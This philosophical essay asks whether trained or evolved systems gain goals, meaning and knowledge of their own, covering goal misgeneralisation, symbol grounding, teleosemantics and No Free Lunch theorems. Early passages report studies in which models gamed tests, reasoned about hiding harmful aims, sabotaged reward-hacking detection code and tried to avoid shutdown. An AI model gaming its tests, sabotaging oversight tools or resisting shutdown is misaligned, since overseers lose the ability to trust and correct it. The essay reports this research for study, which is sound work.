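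where $G$ is the reward that followed. The gradient is the direction in which to change the weights so that the same action becomes more likely, and $G$ determines how far to go. If $G$ is 2, the step is twice as large as if it were 1, and if it is negative, the action becomes less likely. The reward appears only as this multiplier, and the network may never receive it as an input. So a robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin becomes more disposed to do whatever led it to the bin. It may end up caring about rubbish, or bins, or nothing, and an interest in the number itself would be a further result that needs its own explanation.

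Turner's argument removes the default assumption that trained agents aim at reward, but it doesn't establish that they never do. Some agents plan by predicting reward and choosing the action with the highest prediction, so reward is their target by construction. A language model that can work out how a grader awards points might also learn to aim at the points, because that strategy works across many tasks.

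*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the standard demonstration that a system can learn a different aim from the one it was rewarded for. Lauro Langosco and colleagues used a small network to train agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Fourie notes that this retained competence distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from ordinary failure, where a system in unfamiliar surroundings just acts badly.

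There was nothing wrong with the reward, but "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned identical scores on every training level. More training on those levels could not have favoured either goal, so the network learned whichever was easier to learn. Putting the coin in a random place in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. Lehman and colleagues describe an older example of the same problem. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted networks that learned which objects were safe to eat, and they rewarded exactly that, but food and poison always alternated. The networks that evolved had almost no connections. They ignored the object in front of them and reversed whatever their last reward had been. This stopped when the experimenters shuffled the order.

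An observer can list the goals an agent might have learned in CoinRun, but the possibilities for a language model are open-ended. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study from Anthropic by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, reports some that few people would have expected. The researchers gave a pretrained language model information about ways to game programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because a model could game them. At about the same point in training as the model learned to game the tasks, its scores rose on a whole set of tests for unrelated bad behaviour, none of which had been rewarded. When the researchers asked it about its goals, half of its answers contained reasoning about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly reply. When they gave it work on a tool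 for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of attempts. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour persisted in longer tasks where it acted as an agent.

The researchers repeated the training with an instruction that presented gaming the tests as acceptable in this setting. The model still gamed them in more than 99 percent of cases and collected the same rewards, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. This suggests that the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns. The reason may be that the model had read a great deal about cheats and what else they tend to do, so learning "I cheat" affected its other behaviour differently from learning "I do what this exercise asks". The experimenters deliberately combined prior knowledge of the tricks with tasks that were easy to game,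 so their percentages don't estimate how often ordinary training has such effects.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues found a related effect without using any reward. They fine-tuned models, including GPT-4.1, to imitate roughly a thousand examples of harmless gaming, such as text written to satisfy a crude grading method. The trained models then gamed new tasks and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also gave some alarming answers on unrelated subjects, and in some tests it tried to avoid being shut down. Since these models only copied examples, reinforcement learning can't have spread the behaviour, and the content of the examples must explain much of the effect.

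### When selection by X does produce a desire for X

To conclude that a system wants X because training selected it by X, we need three more premises, which the experiments indicate. First, the system must be able to represent X, or something that tracks X wherever the system will operate. Early humans, for example, could not represent genetic fitness. Second, the training situations must separate X from what usually accompanies it, which the CoinRun levels failed to do. Third, the system must choose actions for their results, changing its methods when they stop producing X; otherwise, saying it "wants" X adds nothing to a description of its habits.

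Abel and Ho describe a test that psychologists use for the last condition. Researchers train a rat to find water at one place in a maze, then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, it was pursuing water, and if it keeps going there, it was following a habit. Moving the coin is the same kind of test, and the agents that ran past it failed the test for pursuing the coin. That result doesn't settle whether they had a goal of reaching the end of the level or only a habit of running right. To find out, someone would have to move the end of the level as well.

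A chess program such as AlphaZero meets all the conditions. The only criterion in its training is the result of each game. Across millions of varied positions, almost nothing else correlates reliably with winning, and when the program plays, it looks ahead and prefers moves that lead to better expected results. Saying that it aims to win summarizes how it works well and helps us correctly predict what it will do in new positions. Most criteria for language models meet the conditions much less fully. Human approval correlates with being right, but also with sounding confident and agreeing with the person, and a limited set of comparisons will not distinguish between them.

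Successful behaviour on its own can be badly misleading. In another case that Lehman and colleagues collected, Charles Ofria wanted to stop his self-copying programs from evolving faster replication. He tested every mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates eventually began to climb again, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and not replicate in response, while replicating quickly everywhere else. Selection among mutants fully explains this apparent concealment, since the programs were short pieces of code that could not represent Ofria or his intentions. Similar behaviour in a language model can't by itself establish that the model has a hidden aim. That requires other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or a change in its conduct when it learns that the circumstances are different.

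Some philosophers hold that a history of selection for doing X can give a thing the function of doing X. But having a function isn't enough for having a desire, since a heart has the function of pumping blood without wanting to pump it.

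## If the designer chooses the criterion, whose meaning does the system acquire?

The letters "cat" refer to cats only because people use them that way, whereas a heart pumps blood whether or not anybody thinks about it. Many philosophers hold that the states inside a computer are like the letters, in that designers and users supply all their meaning, however well the program performs. Critics argue that machine learning doesn't avoid this problem, because somebody still chooses the criterion that shapes a trained system's internal states, and the designer's meanings enter through that choice even if nobody writes the states by hand.

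### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Stevan Harnad (1990) imagines someone who has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters. Harnad considers the task difficult but perhaps possible, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages by drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. But a person who had to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary could never find out what any character meant.

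The programs Harnad had in mind are in the position of that second learner. They combine symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret the results, as they can interpret a book, but the interpretation is "parasitic" on meanings in their heads. The symbol grounding problem is how to make the interpretation intrinsic to the system.

Harnad proposed attaching the basic symbols to the senses. A system would learn which features of its sensory input reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, and "horse" would name whatever had those features. It could then build new symbols from old ones, for instance by defining a zebra as a horse with stripes. He suggested that a neural network could learn the features. But the usual kind of network needs feedback on its mistakes, and somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake.

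Two philosophers of information turned this difficulty into a general test. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, reviewed eight proposed solutions and judged each by what they called the zero semantic commitment condition. It has three clauses:

- No innate meaning: nobody may install semantic resources in the agent beforehand.
- No imported meaning: nobody who already understands the symbols may supply semantic resources from outside.
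- Other resources are allowed: the agent may have computational, procedural, perceptual and even "educational" capacities of its own, as long as these are not already semantic.

All eight proposals failed, and some of the breaches are obvious. In one simulation of nine agents, a teacher agent knew the whole vocabulary from the start and taught it to the other eight, so the meanings existed before any learning began.

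Taddeo and Floridi's verdict on Harnad is more debatable. They argue that a supervised network depends on a training set that somebody selected. They add that an unsupervised network, which receives no correct answers, still has built-in biases and needs a person to check afterwards whether its groups make sense. The last point looks weak, because checking a network after training doesn't change it. Similarly, a zoologist who verifies that a monkey's alarm call tracks eagles doesn't give the call its meaning.

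Taddeo and Floridi are even stricter about a robot they call ROS. ROS measures its distance from an object at regular intervals, say 2,000 mm and then 2,015 mm, and plots distance against time. Encounters with similar outcomes produce curves of similar shape, so the robot can group them and use the groups to predict what will happen next. Taddeo and Floridi count the coordinate system itself as imported meaning. But plotting pairs of numbers is a computational procedure, which their third clause allows.

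### Tasks, rewards and fitness formulas

Two of the proposals deal directly with success criteria. Mayo observed in 2003 that sensory data can be divided into categories in a practically infinite number of ways, so an agent needs some bias to choose among them. He proposed that the agent's tasks provide this bias. The agent would form whichever categories helped it do its job, and a general symbol such as "victory" would get its meaning from what victories in chess, tennis and war have in common. Taddeo and Floridi reply that the agent must already understand functions to sort things by function, and Mayo doesn't explain where that understanding comes from.

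Ron Sun tried to show how an agent could acquire such a grasp through trial and error. His system, CLARION, has four layers of neural networks. The first three estimate how good each action is, while the fourth compares the estimates, chooses a course of action, and adds an explicit rule to a symbolic level. CLARION's symbols therefore stand for ways of using things that it has learned from experience. CLARION learns the estimates by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that assigns a value to each action in each state. After each step, it moves the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the discount factor $\gamma$ times the estimate for the best next action.

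Suppose an agent opens a door, which earns nothing, and then collects food worth 10 points. All its estimates start at zero, and for simplicity it corrects each error in full. On the first trip, it learns that collecting the food is worth 10. On the second trip, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the error for opening the door is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$, so the estimated value of opening the door rises to 9.

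Taddeo and Floridi find the breach obvious, since the programmer determines the tasks, the goals and what counts as success or failure. The programmer did set the 10 points and the 0.9, but didn't write a reward for doors. The door acquired its value because, in that environment, it led to food. The reward determines what is worth doing, but a further argument is needed to show that it also determines what the agent's internal states are about.

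Sun had another line of defence, which was that agents might evolve their basic directedness towards things. Taddeo and Floridi reject this as well, on the grounds that artificial selection only automates the programmer's criteria. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent grounds its symbols autonomously only if no semantic resources were built into it or came from outside.
2. In a genetic algorithm, a fitness formula and an environment determine which agents reproduce.
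3. The programmer chooses both, with a particular kind of agent in mind.
4. A criterion that someone chooses in this way is a semantic resource from outside.
5. So agents that evolve under it do not ground their symbols autonomously.

The first premise restates the condition, and the next two describe most experiments well enough. The fourth is vulnerable because a formula need not transmit to the agents any of the understanding the programmer used to choose it. In Floreano and Mondada's battery experiment, the best robot evolved an internal signal that varied with its place in the arena. If the signal was about anything, the formula didn't specify what, because nothing in the formula referred to places.

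Selective breeding raises the same doubt. Shepherds have bred collies for generations to a clear idea of good herding, yet nobody concludes that a collie's perception of a sheep is about a sheep only because the shepherd interprets it that way. Taddeo and Floridi could answer that the collie's ancestors already perceived things and breeders merely redirected this ability, whereas a random network has no such ability to begin with. That distinction is fair, but it changes the question from who does the selecting to whether selection can produce meaning where there was none. If our own minds evolved from mindless beginnings, something must have produced meaning in this way at least once.

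### Does the critics' own solution pass their test?

Two years later, Taddeo and Floridi's *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007) offered a solution meant to satisfy the condition. Its basic idea is that a symbol's first meaning is the internal state that an action puts the agent in. The action's purpose doesn't matter at this stage. A robot that turns left by accident enters the same state as one that turns left to avoid a wall, so the symbol gets the same meaning either way.

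Each agent consists of two machines. Machine 1 moves and senses, and every interaction $e$ with the environment puts it in an internal state $S = f(e)$. Machine 2 has no direct contact with the environment. It reads Machine 1's state at a coarser resolution, takes an unused symbol from a stock, and stores the two together, so the symbol is a function of a function, $g(f(e))$. If Machine 1 later sends a state that Machine 2 can't distinguish from a stored one, Machine 2 uses the stored symbol again. Taddeo and Floridi illustrate this with an imaginary robot, FOTOC:

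| What FOTOC does | State of Machine 1 | What Machine 2 distinguishes | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left by 15° | Left | Turning | A |
| Turns left by 30° | Left | Turning | A |
| Turns right | Right | Turning | A |
| Continues straight ahead | Maintain | Not turning | B |

The English words in the table are an observer's labels, and the robot has only the states and the symbols. Symbol A covers a whole class of actions because the robot's hardware can't distinguish between them, without anyone specifying that they belong together. Taddeo and Floridi compare this to a plant that turns towards blue light. The plant still turns under a blue filter but not under a red one, and it needs no concept of blue to do so.

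This seems reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with their verdict on ROS. They treat a fixed resolution that groups turns together as part of FOTOC's body, but a fixed format that groups encounters together as imported meaning.

The evolutionary step raises a more serious problem. The first generation of agents doesn't yet reuse symbols consistently, so it has to learn to. Taddeo and Floridi propose Hebb's rule, by which a connection grows stronger the more often its two ends are active together, so pairings that happen to occur often become stable. They anticipate the objection that Hebb's rule is itself a bias from outside, and they answer it with ELSA, an algorithm for local selection. In ELSA, agents draw energy from their own niche instead of being ranked against the whole population. Agents with the same feature share that feature's bonus, which favours variety. Taddeo and Floridi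 ask the reader to suppose that in some niches, agents gain energy by following Hebb's rule. Those agents would then thrive without a supervisor.

Local selection removes the central ranking, but the programmer still sets the energies. The ELSA paper describes the environment as a data structure that attaches an energy bonus to every feature the agents may develop, and in a simulation the programmer writes that structure. Premises 2 and 3 of the argument against Sun therefore apply to these agents too.

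Taddeo and Floridi say they are describing only one possible way for agents to learn the rule, so they might reply that in nature nobody would need to set the energies. Sun could say the same about the evolution of his agents. Either a useful bias in the environment is acceptable, and their objection to Sun's genetic algorithm fails, or it isn't, and their praxical solution fails their own test.

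Vincent Müller argued in *Which Symbol Grounding Problem Should We Try to Solve?* (2015) that nothing can satisfy the zero condition, including the praxical solution. He thinks the sensible problem is how to explain and reproduce the role of meaning in an agent's behaviour. Krystyna Bielecka also rejected the solution in *Why Taddeo and Floridi Did Not Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2015). Selmer Bringsjord argued the same year that even if the solution worked, it would show only that robots can connect symbols with what they perceive and communicate in a less than human way, as many animals do. He takes the symbol grounding problem to be the much harder one of understanding human language.

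Luc Steels had meanwhile claimed success in *The Symbol Grounding Problem Has Been Solved. So What's Next?* (2008). In his group's experiments, artificial agents play guessing games. A speaker picks an object, finds a category that separates it from the others in view and utters a name. The hearer guesses which object is meant, and both adjust their categories and words depending on whether the guess was right. Over many games, the agents develop a shared vocabulary that no person wrote. They escape Harnad's merry-go-round because their words connect with things they perceive. The experiments would not satisfy the zero condition as it was applied to CLARION, however, because Steels designed the game and decided what counts as winning.

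The dispute over whether the problem is solved is thus largely about what a solution may use. The praxical solution also has a difficulty unrelated to outside help. Taddeo and Floridi kept purpose out of the first stage to satisfy their condition, which left no standard by which a symbol could be wrong. Suppose dust covers FOTOC's light sensor, so that the robot enters its "dark" state in bright sunshine and produces the matching symbol. If the symbol means the internal state, the symbol is correct, because the robot is in that state, even though an observer would call it a mistake.

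### How selection makes error possible

The most developed philosophical theories of representation are meant to supply that standard. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière explain why correlation isn't enough. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke can't misrepresent fire. Certain neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges because natural selection preserved them for doing so. If one fires when no edge is there, it misrepresents the scene.

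Theories of this type are often called teleosemantic. Ruth Millikan developed one in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and one of her favourite examples is the beaver's tail slap. When a beaver slaps the water, other beavers dive. Many slaps are false alarms, but the slap still means danger because diving helped past beavers only when there was danger. Its meaning depends on the condition under which the response helped, not on how often that condition holds.

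Fred Dretske put more emphasis on learning. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates his theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird already has a visual state that correlates with red pellets. Their taste rewards pecking at them, so the bird comes to peck when it is in that state. The correlation helps to explain why the state came to cause pecking, and for Dretske the state now represents red pellets.

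The content of the bird's visual state doesn't depend on who supplied the pellets. If an experimenter had made the red ones tasty and the blue ones bitter, thereby choosing the bird's criterion of success, the state would still represent red pellets. This is the main reply to the argument from the programmer's fitness formula. On a selection-history theory, premise 4 is false because an outside criterion can help give a state its content without supplying that content ready-made.

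Dretske himself didn't extend the theory to machines. According to Butlin, he claimed in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence requires learning and an artificial thing can't be a product of learning. Butlin finds the claim surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning networks a few years earlier. The claim fits a thermostat, whose maker wires the temperature sensor to the heating, but not a system that forms its own connections in response to feedback.

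AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories from examples that people had labelled. Butlin suggests that some pattern of activity in the network may correlate with pictures of pandas, and that training preserved the pattern's connection to the label "panda" because of this correlation. The pattern would then meet Dretske's conditions for representing pandas.

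If the labellers had consistently called red pandas "pandas" as well, training would have preserved a pattern that responded to both animals. On a selection-history theory, that pattern would be working properly when it responded to a red panda, even if the developers had wanted it to detect only giant pandas. Its content would come from the feedback the network received, so the developers could be wrong about what the content was.

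The example also exposes a weakness in these theories. The training history fits "panda", "picture of a panda" and "picture that a labeller would call a panda" equally well. The same problem arises with frogs. A frog snaps at flies, but it also snaps at small dark pellets, and its ancestors' success can be described as catching flies, catching food or catching small dark moving things. Selection may narrow down a state's content without determining it completely. Because this problem affects both frogs and networks, it gives no reason to grant content to one and deny it to the other.

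A history-based theory has another consequence that many people find hard to accept. If lightning in a swamp happened to assemble a perfect copy of a living person, the copy would behave exactly like the original, but none of its states would represent anything yet because it would have no selection history. Butlin takes the corresponding view of agency and accepts that the copy wouldn't immediately be an agent.

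### Functions for the parts, goals for the whole

Butlin asks how selection and learning give rise to functions and goals, leaving representation aside. Both processes preserve features because of what those features do. Natural selection changes the traits in a population according to how many offspring their bearers leave, while learning changes the connections in a single system according to the feedback it receives. A preserved feature's function is to produce the effects that caused it to be preserved.

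Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in tying functions to particular processes, including natural selection and learning from feedback, because an effect that helps something persist is not always its function. A gas hose may go on leaking because the fumes overcome everyone who comes to mend it, yet harming repairers is not the leak's function. Learning can still give a system functions when a designer chooses the feedback. Butlin notes that, in all real cases, the ability to learn itself comes either from natural selection or from design by intelligent agents.

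Butlin proposes that only agents have goals, and that a system is an agent when it learns to produce outputs for what they contribute over a whole episode. On this account, AlexNet has parts with functions but no goals, because its answers don't affect which picture comes next and the feedback gives the correct label each time. By contrast, DQN, a reinforcement learner that played Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score, had to learn which moves made later points possible.

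In Butlin's account of agency, how a system learned matters more than what it does. Engineers could record DQN's moves and train a second network to imitate them by supervised learning. The two networks would play identically, but Butlin counts only the first as an agent, because the imitator's training never responded to the consequences of its moves. Language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents on this account either, because their guesses in training don't change what they see next.

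Butlin uses "goal" in a weaker sense than the ordinary one, to mean a standard that applies to the whole system. He says explicitly that it doesn't describe what someone has in mind when acting, or the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. The CoinRun agents could therefore have a goal in his sense even if running to the right was only a habit. His account also makes no exception for rewards written by someone else, so an agent can have goals of this kind even if a designer chose its reward.

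### Can text alone connect a system to the world?

Large language models appear to be in much the same position as Harnad's learner, since they may receive only text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in the castaways' place. Even if its replies are convincing, the octopus apparently means nothing by the word "coconut", because it has never encountered one.

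A language model turns words into vectors, which are lists of numbers, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call its version of the difficulty the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five things that people mean by grounding:

- referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it is about
- sensorimotor grounding, which connects it to representations of sights, sounds and movements
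- relational grounding, which connects it to other words
- communicative grounding, in which speakers establish a shared understanding
- epistemic grounding, which connects it to stored information

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding link representations to further representations. Suppose brain implants recorded everything millions of people perceive and do from birth, and a model was trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would connect the word "football" with many images and kicking movements, but it would have had no more direct contact with a football than a text model has. Adding cameras or a body therefore isn't enough to ground a model's representations, and they argue that it isn't necessary either.

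Evidence suggests that text carries a good deal of structure from the world. Researchers have predicted the coordinates of cities from language models' internal representations more accurately than chance. In another experiment, GPT-3 was given a few colour terms paired with numerical colour codes, and it performed well at giving codes for other terms. But matching structure doesn't establish reference by itself. Many different sets of representations could be internally coherent, and something has to tie one of them to this world.

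Coelho Mollo and Millière think that causal and historical relations tie a model's internal states to the world, and that models fine-tuned with human feedback are particularly good candidates for having such ties. Their theory suggests that feedback matters because it changes what training preserves. Next-word prediction preserves whatever helps a model continue a text, true or not. If people then reward accurate answers, training preserves some internal states because they keep the answers in line with the facts, and those states acquire the function of tracking facts. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow for reference without such feedback in limited domains.

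Taddeo and Floridi objected that a system can't ground its own symbols if humans set its standard of success, but here a human standard helps connect the system with the world. That connection depends on the quality of the feedback. If raters can't tell a true answer from a falsehood stated confidently, the training history doesn't separate states that track the truth from states that track what raters will believe. Tests that run a program and check the result avoid this ambiguity, but only for the properties they measure.

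Two later works dispute the conclusion in different ways. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) treats any reference a language model has as derivative. People's dealings with things shape language, which shapes the training data, which in turn shape the model's parameters. Researchers can detect and manipulate features inside trained models that seem to correspond to particular entities, which suggests that the models use this inherited structure, but its source is still human practice.

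That description of the route is hard to dispute, but it may not make the reference any less the model's own. Most people know about Antarctica only through what others have written or shown them, and their thoughts are still about Antarctica. But a human reader has seen snow and can build on that, as "zebra" builds on "horse" and "stripes" in Harnad's example. A text-only model has no such starting point, so its claim to reference of its own is weaker than that of a robot that evolved among real walls.

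In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Florin Cojocariu (2026) rejects the selection-history approach altogether. He holds that organisms achieve grounding through encounters with a world that matters to them, and that basic minds can do this without representational content. If he is right, no history of feedback will ground a language model, whether the feedback comes from a designer or from nature. His view therefore doesn't support the complaint that a designer chose the criterion.

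### Are human meanings derived too?

Daniel Dennett thought that people who sharply distinguish a machine's borrowed meanings from our own original ones misunderstand where ours come from. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) he begins with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine in a certain internal state, and if a worthless slug also puts it in that state, the machine has made an error. Someone then moves the machine to Panama and keeps using it because a local coin happens to produce the same state. The state is now correct when the Panamanian coin produces it and an error when a quarter does, although nothing inside the machine has changed. The state's meaning depends on what people use the machine for.

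Dennett next imagines a person who wants to survive in cold storage until the twenty-fifth century. She builds a robot to carry her capsule, find energy and avoid danger. She can't foresee every situation, so the robot must form its own plans and subsidiary goals, some of which may conflict with her interests. On the usual view, all the robot's meanings still derive from hers, however sophisticated it becomes. But Richard Dawkins had described organisms, including humans, as survival machines for their genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's meanings are derived, ours are derived in the same way from natural selection, and nobody has the kind of original meaning his opponents want.

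The strongest answer is that our meanings can't be derived from natural selection the way a written word's meaning is derived from speakers, because selection has no thoughts. Jerry Fodor pressed this point against Dennett in "Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin" (1996), arguing that our meanings can't come from the intentions of Mother Nature because there is no Mother Nature to have any. On this view, any meaning selection produced in us is original, while the robot's is derived because its builder had intentions.

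The answer rebuts the claim that human meanings are borrowed, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the robot's must be. If selection without a mind can produce meaning, then the selector doesn't need to understand anything. The remaining question is whether a selector's understanding, when present, prevents the meaning from being the robot's own.

Two populations of robots could go through the same variations, failures and copying among the same walls and chargers. In one, a programmer's formula determines which designs are copied, while in the other, the terrain happens to destroy and spare the same designs. The surviving robots would have identical parts, and those parts would have survived because of the same effects. A critic who grants meaning only to the robots selected by the terrain would have to hold that the programmer's thoughts removed meaning from her robots without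 making any physical difference to them.

A critic could answer that the programmer's robots are tools, and that tools get their functions from their makers' intentions. This is partly right, since a corkscrew is for opening bottles even if it has never opened one. But a trained system has a second possible source of function, its selection history, which can conflict with its makers' intentions. The researchers who ran GenProg wanted it to repair a sorting program, but the change that survived satisfied a test by returning an empty list. Its selection history made passing the test the change's function, although the researchers intended the program to sort. This conflict couldn't arise if all the system's standards came from its designers' intentions.

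The objection from the designer's choice shows that the standard of success came from outside the system. Taddeo and Floridi asked for agents that develop their meanings entirely from scratch, and they are right that systems trained on a programmer's rewards don't do this. But it doesn't follow that such systems lack meaning. On a selection-history theory, whether they have it depends on whether their internal states track something, whether training preserved those states because they track it, and whether the system uses them accordingly. A robot with an evolved signal for its position near a charger has a good claim to meeting all three conditions. A language model has a partial claim, which varies with the subject and with how well its feedback distinguished truth from plausibility.

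## Where does the knowledge in an evolved or trained solution come from?

Even if a system's internal states have a meaning of their own, its designer may still have supplied everything it knows, because a person wrote the criterion and training may only have drawn out a solution already implicit in it. The argument from design for the existence of God similarly assumes that a machine can't show more design than its maker put in. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), attacked that assumption in "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" (1952), arguing that a machine can outplay its designer if it learns from experience. A chess machine that varies its play at random and keeps the variations that win will pick up things its builder never knew, so the builder and the environment in effect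 design it together.

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, addressed the obvious objection that an intelligence amplifier selects only what its designer made it select. Medieval engineers could have argued in the same way that no machine worked by a man gives out more work than he puts in. A stoker gets more work out of an engine than he puts in, without violating the conservation of energy, because his shovelling releases the much larger energy of the coal. Ashby wanted to amplify selection in the same way. He thought producing candidate answers was easy, since a child doodling at random could write down a correct equation, but the child couldn't reject the wrong ones.

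Choosing one of $N$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 N$ bits. In his example, someone who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, makes a 1-bit selection by deciding to ring Green. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. The 1-bit choice directed this larger selection, but the extra bits came from the telephone company, which had printed each number next to its name. Without the directory, the secretary would have had to dial at random and ask who answered.

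Ashby had built a machine that could find stable settings without a directory of them. His Homeostat was a set of four electrical boxes that acted on one another. Whenever their needles strayed from the centre, it switched to another setting from a random table of about 300,000 combinations, and it stopped when the needles were stable again. Ashby supplied the condition and the table, but the electrical behaviour of the boxes determined which settings would restore stability, and he hadn't worked those out beforehand.

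Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* argues that a chess program can play no better than its author if the author lists every good move, but can play better if it computes more alternatives and remembers its successes and failures. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s learned to beat Samuel.

Random variation alone is too slow to be practical, though. Ashby imagined a problem with 1,000 components and 100 possibilities for each. Testing every combination would take $100^{1000}$ trials. If each component can be judged separately, 100,000 trials are enough, which takes little more than a day at one trial per second. Whether a machine can outdo its designer in practice therefore depends heavily on how the problem is structured.

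### When no search beats guessing

David Wolpert and William Macready made that dependence precise. Their setting has a finite set of candidates and a scoring rule $f$ that gives each candidate one of finitely many scores. A search algorithm tests candidates one at a time and may use the scores it has seen to choose the next. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that

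$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where $d_m^y$ is the sequence of scores found in $m$ tests and the sum runs over every possible scoring rule. Averaged over all rules, hill climbing does no better than random guessing, or than an algorithm that deliberately goes downhill.

To see why, take three candidates that can each score 0 or 1, which allows eight scoring rules, and suppose a search is looking for a 1. Whichever candidate it picks at each step, the first test finds a 1 under four of the rules, the second under two more, and the third under one more. The remaining rule scores every candidate 0. No search strategy does better than another, because a score never gives any information about the untested candidates. Häggström (2006), in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck laid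 face down, where no order of turning the cards is better than any other.

If the searcher knows that scores never fall from left to right, only the rules 000, 001, 011 and 111 remain. A search that starts on the right finds a 1 on its first try under three of these rules, while one that starts on the left does so under only one. Knowledge of how the scores are arranged has made one search better than the other.

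The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Repeated tests of the same candidate don't count.
- The algorithm learns about the scoring rule only by testing candidates.
- Performance depends only on the scores found, so computing time is irrelevant.
- All possible scoring rules have equal weight.

In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe a version that relaxes the last assumption. The result holds for a smaller set of equally likely rules if and only if shuffling the scores of any rule in the set always gives another rule in the set. They consider practical problems unlikely to have this property. The left-to-right rules above lack it, since shuffling 001 can give 100. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), such theorems do not exist for functions of real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases. Digital computers,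 however, represent numbers with finitely many digits.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that the real world not being uniformly random isn't enough reason to dismiss the theorem. He uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool, without claiming that it describes the world. A non-uniform world might favour hill climbing, but it might equally favour going downhill. Performance depends on how well the algorithm is aligned with the problems it actually meets, so anyone who defends an algorithm has to identify a regularity that it exploits.

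Wolpert gives the example of cross-validation, in which a researcher tests several learning methods on data the methods weren't trained on and keeps the most accurate. A colleague who kept the least accurate instead would predict new cases just as well, averaged over all possible worlds. Nobody would follow the colleague, and Wolpert thinks they would be right not to, but he says that nobody has managed to formalise the assumption about the world that justifies the usual practice. Learning from data thus depends on knowledge that isn't in the data or the loss.

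### The weasel and its 133 bits

William Dembski, a mathematician and a leading advocate of intelligent design (the view that living things show signs of an intelligent cause), and the engineer Robert Marks tried to measure how much a successful search owes to such knowledge. In "Conservation of Information in Search" (2009), they compare the probability $p$ that blind search hits a target with the probability $q$ that an assisted search does. The *active information* is

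$$I_+ = \log_2 \frac{q}{p}$$

It is the difference between the difficulty of the original problem, $-\log_2 p$, and the difficulty that remains with assistance, $-\log_2 q$.

Their best-known target came from Richard Dawkins. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), he had a computer start with a random string of 28 characters, each a capital letter or a space, and copy it many times with occasional errors. The computer then chose the copy most like the line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, from *Hamlet*, and bred from that. His first run reached the line in 43 generations. With 27 symbols in each of 28 places, there are $27^{28}$ strings, or about $1.2 \times 10^{40}$, and a single blind guess has difficulty

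$$-\log_2 p = 28 \log_2 27 \approx 133 \text{ bits}$$

Dawkins's program is practically certain to succeed in the end, so $q$ is close to 1 and the active information is about 133 bits.

The Panda's Thumb's *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) puts the figure at about 124 bits by comparing numbers of tries, $10^{40}$ for blind search and 728 for one version of the program. The difference of nine or ten bits is the logarithm of 728. It matters because the measure can count extra guesses as knowledge. A blind search that makes 1,000 guesses is roughly 1,000 times as likely to succeed as one that makes a single guess. If the comparison ignored the number of tries, that advantage would count as almost 10 bits of active information, even though the searcher would know nothing more about the target. A fair comparison has to give both searches the same number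 of tries.

Dembski and Marks analysed Dawkins's program as a "partitioned" search, which locks each letter in place once it is correct. A reader correctly objected in a comment under *Dembski and Marks Get One Past the Reviewers* (2009) that Dawkins's program doesn't do this. But both methods score strings by comparing them with the same stored line, so the error makes little difference to where the information comes from.

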